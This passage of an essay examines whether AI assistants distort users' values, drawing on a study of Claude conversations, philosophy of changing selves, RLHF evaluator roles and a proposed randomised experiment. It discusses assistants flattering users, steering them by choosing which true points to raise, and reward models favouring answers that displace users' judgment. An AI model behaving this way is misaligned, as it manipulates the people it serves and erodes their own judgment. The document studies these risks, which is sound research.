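The finding of no distorted value judgments is only partly reassuring, because the researchers could recognise one only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, for example by expressing resentment at having ignored her own instincts. A person who had fully adopted the assistant's values would have no reason to say this, so the method is least able to detect the most complete changes. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their figures for actual distortion as a lower bound.

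The figures for potential have a different weakness. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels. The model could therefore have confused some moderate and severe cases, which could noticeably change the rate of something that occurs in only one conversation in a thousand.

In separate data from users who chose to rate their conversations, conversations with moderate or severe potential to displace the user's judgment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The increase could come from changes in the models, in who gave ratings or in how much people trusted AI systems. Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average, which fits the experiments on flattery. Training models for more than approval may not solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested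 a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential to displace the user's judgment.

Each record covers a single conversation, so the study can't show whether a woman who asks in January if she should feel guilty about moving still makes up her own mind in December. Qiu and colleagues suggest that researchers outside the AI companies could study such changes with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen users. Over several months, one group could see replies that drew on everything the assistant had learned about them, and another could see replies that didn't. Researchers would need to ask both groups separate questions about what they notice, what they believe and how they weigh one concern against another. Without the answers about how people weigh concerns, researchers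 couldn't tell whether even a large change was a change in values.

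## How to tell an improved value from a distorted one

Suppose researchers had established that the woman with the job offer had really changed. In week one she put her partner first. After a month of talking to her assistant, she gave her career more weight, in both what she said and what she did. The researchers still wouldn't know whether the assistant had helped her or talked her out of a value she had good reason to keep.

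The four views differ on how to tell an improved value from a distorted one. If she arrived with a goal, that goal provides the standard. If she formed her priorities during the exchange, there was no finished goal to compare them with. People who want to limit influence have to decide which influence to forbid, and people who want both sides to keep changing have to decide which changes are worth having. Both groups could judge a change by whether she approves of it beforehand, afterwards or once she knows what caused it, or by how it came about and what the system stood to gain from it.

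### Approval beforehand

The woman's change fails the test of earlier approval, because in week one she would have been dismayed to hear that she would soon put work ahead of her partner. The test protects well against manipulation, since a manipulator usually wants to produce a preference that the victim would have rejected.

This test also protects bad values. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if this happens, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Many people would side with him. But a young snob could say the same about becoming generous, and the test would protect his snobbery too.

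L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience (2014) raises a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that such an experience teaches people what something is like, which they could not have learned without it, and changes what they care about most. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. Paul (2019) also imagines being invited to become a vampire, when no amount of research beforehand can reveal what being one is like. If the woman cannot know what a life built around the new job would be like, her disapproval in week one is poorly informed, as her approval would have been.

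Critics reply that people often know more than this. Someone who has brought up a much younger brother knows a good deal about parenthood. People also don't always need to know what an experience is like. If everyone who looks into a mystery box enjoys it, looking is a sensible choice. The woman could ask people who have moved for work. Sarah Moss points out that such testimony helps only those who can rule out being exceptions. If half of all movers are glad they went, but only one in ten of those who left a partner behind are, the woman can't rely on the 50 per cent figure.

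Her change was also gradual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that love often changes people this way, through decades of coffees and dinners, none of which transforms anyone on its own. The woman could have approved of each next conversation and still ended up with priorities she would have rejected at the start, so consenting to every step is not the same as approving of the result.

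### Approval afterwards

The woman's change easily passes the test of later approval, since she is pleased with it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines why later approval can mislead. In an example close to the woman's case, someone chooses between a job that pays very well but takes eighty hours a week and one that pays less but leaves time for family. Someone who expects to be glad they took the second job seems to have a good reason to take it. Harman thinks this reasoning works when the later gladness is a sign that the choice was better.

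Being happy with a change in one's values doesn't always show that the change was an improvement. A drug could warp a person's perceptions so that she makes terrible choices and is happy with them. Requiring the later preference to be reasonable would exclude this case, but not Harman's example of the Army Reserves. In that example, a man who doesn't mind being lazy and likes to challenge authority knows that the army would make him tough and respectful, and that he would then value those traits. His later preference would be reasonable, but Harman denies that it gives him a reason to enlist. What people can reasonably want depends partly on who they have become and whom they love, so a preference can be reasonable after a change even if it wasn't before.

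People may also be glad of their choice whichever way they choose. If the woman takes the job, she will come to value her new colleagues and the work she has grown into. If she stays, she will value the home she has made with her partner. Her later approval would therefore vindicate the assistant whichever way it had pushed her.

Sharma and colleagues came close to using this test when they looked for distorted values in conversations with Claude. Their criteria excluded cases of "genuine moral learning", in which a user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents her values. Requiring reflection is a useful addition, but a user who had been successfully manipulated would also feel that the new view was her own.

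Requiring every version of her to approve, as unambiguous desirability does, gives a veto to versions that only manipulation could create.

### Giving each self a share

Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), offers a compromise for people who have to make a decision while their values are changing. A person should choose as if on behalf of a group made up of her past, present and future selves. Each self scores an outcome o, and the group's score is the weighted sum

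U(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o)

where u is a self's score, w is its weight, and the weights add up to one. Uncertain outcomes also count in proportion to how likely she now thinks they are.

Suppose that in week one the woman gives staying 7 points and the job 4, and that in week four she gives staying 5 and the job 7. If both selves have equal weight, staying averages 6 and the job 5.5, and staying scores higher whenever her week-one self has more than 40 per cent of the weight. But if the conversations had made her keener on the job, so that she gave it 10 in week four, the job would average 7 and staying 6. An assistant could therefore change the result by strengthening her new preference. Averaging the scores also requires a point to mean the same to both selves, and Paul doubts that such comparisons make sense.

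Pettigrew accepts that reason does not determine how much weight to give past, present and future selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post for the blog Open for Debate, he argues that people owe something to future selves who will live with a decision, and to past selves who made sacrifices for them, but that these obligations still allow many different weightings. In his book, he also gives more weight to selves who are psychologically close to the present one.

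Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, shows how following one's present values can go wrong. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can commit a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows that in retirement he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should follow his present values. Burri adds Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but knows she will later prefer the charity. The same reasoning favours the portraits, even though her later values seem better. Pettigrew's method could give better values more weight, but someone would first have to decide which values are better, which is what Fernanda needs to know.

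### Approval after learning of the influence

Suppose the woman reads a record of the whole month and sees that the assistant mentioned her career twice as often as it mentioned her partner. If she still stands by her new priorities, her approval is better evidence that they are an improvement than it would have been without that knowledge.

This resembles part of reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls proposed for moral philosophy. A person starts with her considered judgments, compares them with principles and the arguments for and against those principles, and revises the judgments or the principles until they agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, considered judgments come from someone who is well informed, isn't frightened or upset, and doesn't stand to gain or lose by the answer. Rawls had questions such as justice in mind, whereas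 the woman has a stake in her own career. But she can still check the facts and avoid deciding on a lonely evening.

In the narrow version of the method, the woman would only smooth out inconsistencies in her week-one judgments. The wide version, which Rawls endorsed, allows her to change her mind completely, so a move towards her career could be a success. Rawls also set aside judgments people make with hesitation. Critics object that this can entrench a bad starting point. Someone on the far right may have only a faint and uncertain sympathy for equality that might deserve to grow. The woman's ambition may have been equally faint and uncertain in week one.

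The test of informed approval fails for cults. A member may learn exactly how the cult influenced her and still approve, because she judges that influence by values it produced, including the belief that people need such treatment to see the truth.

Norman Daniels proposed a rule against a similar circularity in reflective equilibrium. A background theory adds support to a principle only if it rests on different judgments from the ones that already support the principle. Suppose the woman says that the assistant merely uncovered an ambition she had suppressed for years. If her only evidence is how much her career matters to her now, this theory adds no support. It would add some if she also had an old diary full of abandoned career plans.

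People can also reject a good change because they dislike where it came from. If the woman learned that a random setting had made the assistant talk about careers, she might go back to her old priorities out of annoyance, even though the assistant's arguments were sound.

### Reasons a person could refuse

Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem* (2023) that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. On this view, both manipulation and lock-in are harms. Legitimacy here depends on how a change came about, so a legitimate change may still be for the worse.

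Ammann compares people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something and keeps going to concerts until he hears it. Another joins a cult that uses coercion and drugs to instil a love of jazz in its members. A third picks it up from videos that a recommender system keeps offering. Ammann provisionally judges such changes by how far the person directs them and can slow, stop or redirect them. The concertgoer has this control, the cult member does not, and the viewer is somewhere in between.

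The woman seems to meet it too. Every point the assistant made was true, she rejected several, and she could have stopped at any time. But the assistant also chose which points to make, and she could not reject that choice. Suppose there are twenty good points, ten on each side, and time for only ten. If the assistant raises eight for the job and two for staying, and she rejects half of each, she ends up with four reasons to go and one to stay. An assistant with the opposite habit would leave her with one reason to go and four to stay.

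Some good changes fail the test because they don't come from reasons. If the woman came to love her partner more after nursing him through a long illness, she might be unable to name an argument that had persuaded her, but few people would call the change a distortion.

### A system with nothing to gain

One could instead trust a change in values if the AI system had no stake in which way they changed. This is a sensible rule for developers because it removes a motive for manipulation. However, whether a system passes can depend on how one describes its stake. The woman's assistant passes if the question is whether it has a reason to prefer the job to her partner, because it has none. But if its developers train it on her approval, it gains by agreeing with whichever she favours that day, and on that description it fails.

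A system can also push people in one direction without gaining from it, as the thinking partners that Rahman and colleagues tested seem to have done. But someone with a large stake can be right. The woman's partner has more to lose than anyone, and may still be the person best able to point out what she has overlooked.

### What an evaluator's judgment is for

When the woman rates an answer, her rating may also help train an assistant for other people. What counts as distortion then depends on why the developers wanted her judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for evaluators. They can extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time to look at. They can give evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can exercise authority, as a representative group whose decisions give the developers reason to act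 even if the developers disagree.

Suppose 100 evaluators consider whether an assistant should mention the salary before the partner in cases like the woman's. At first 40 say yes, but after a month of grading the system's answers, 60 say yes. Coyne's roles imply different verdicts on this change.

| Role of the evaluators | When the change is a distortion |
|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | The designers would have said no |
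| Giving evidence about a fact | The new answers are less accurate |
| Giving evidence about a community | The community itself has not moved |
| Exercising authority | The system or the company interfered with how they decided |

The evaluators might have become wiser during their month of grading answers. Their judgments would then be worse evidence of what the public thinks, because the public has not had that experience. If the evaluators hold authority, even a change towards a better answer is suspect when the system produced it by manipulation.

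Coyne finds that developers often leave the evaluators' role unclear or mix roles that conflict. The InstructGPT researchers mostly treated evaluators as extensions of themselves. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75 per cent agreement with themselves as a soft cut-off when choosing evaluators. This approach is coherent, but it would make no sense for a company that claimed to be consulting the public. Such a company would also seem to hand over responsibility while keeping control. The roles of evidence and authority are easier to combine. People obey a jury, for example, partly because it tends to get the facts right and partly because of how its members were chosen.

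Coyne recommends using evidence for questions that have a factual answer or a community standard. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no standard settles the question, Coyne says designers should either use their own judgment or give a representative group the authority to decide.

One click from the woman can involve all of these roles. If she marks an answer down for getting the rent wrong, she is giving evidence. If she marks it down for putting money before her partner, she has authority over how the assistant advises her, because it is her life, but not over how it advises strangers. Coyne thinks that a lone evaluator doesn't have that wider authority, and that a group has it only if it is random or representative and, probably, has the developers' consent.

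### Testing the tests

Researchers could recruit people who have at least two months to choose between a distant job and a partner who wants to stay, and randomly assign them to five groups:

- One group writes about the decision without AI, for as long as the others spend talking.
- Two groups talk to an assistant that makes only true points but leans mildly towards the career.
- Two groups talk to an assistant that leans just as mildly towards the relationship.

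In each pair, one group learns right after the conversations which way the assistant leaned, and sees the points it left out. The other group gets the same information six weeks later, before anyone has to decide. Everyone fills in a questionnaire about their values before the conversations, right after them, and at six weeks. At the start, they also rate how much they would welcome a change in either direction, and at six weeks, how glad they are of any change.

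The number of people needed per group is roughly

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference.

| Difference to detect (d) | People per group | People in five groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 500 |
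| 0.3 | 178 | 890 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 2,000 |

A difference of 0.4 is close to the immediate shifts that Rahman and colleagues found, so 100 people per group would be enough to detect a similar shift or to test whether disclosure removes it completely. If disclosure only halved the shift, the groups would differ by 0.2, and each would need 400 people. Adjusting for people's starting scores would roughly halve these group sizes if those scores correlated at 0.7 with the later ones. If a fifth of participants dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit 625 people to finish with 500.

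If the groups whose assistants leaned in opposite directions still differed after six weeks, the lean would have had a lasting effect. If both groups moved the same way compared with the people who wrote alone, the conversations might have helped them notice something, or both assistants might share a bias. If the gap between the groups closed after people learned what their assistant had left out, that would suggest the gap had depended on their not knowing. If people were equally glad of changes in opposite directions, we could not judge from their gladness which direction was better.

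The study could therefore measure approval at each stage and how approval changes after disclosure. Mostly, the system's developers would have to say whether it had a stake, because they know what they rewarded. The study could count how often people refused a reason, but it could not show that a particular person who accepted one could have refused it. No experiment can settle whether the earlier or the later self should decide, how much weight each deserves, or whether a reason for caring more about a career is a good one.

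We also could not be sure what caused the woman's own change. If the career-leaning assistant shifted people's scores by 0.4 standard deviations and the scores follow a bell curve, about 66 per cent of people using it would end up above the midpoint of the group without AI. But 50 per cent would have been above it anyway, and we could not tell from her score alone whether she was one of them.
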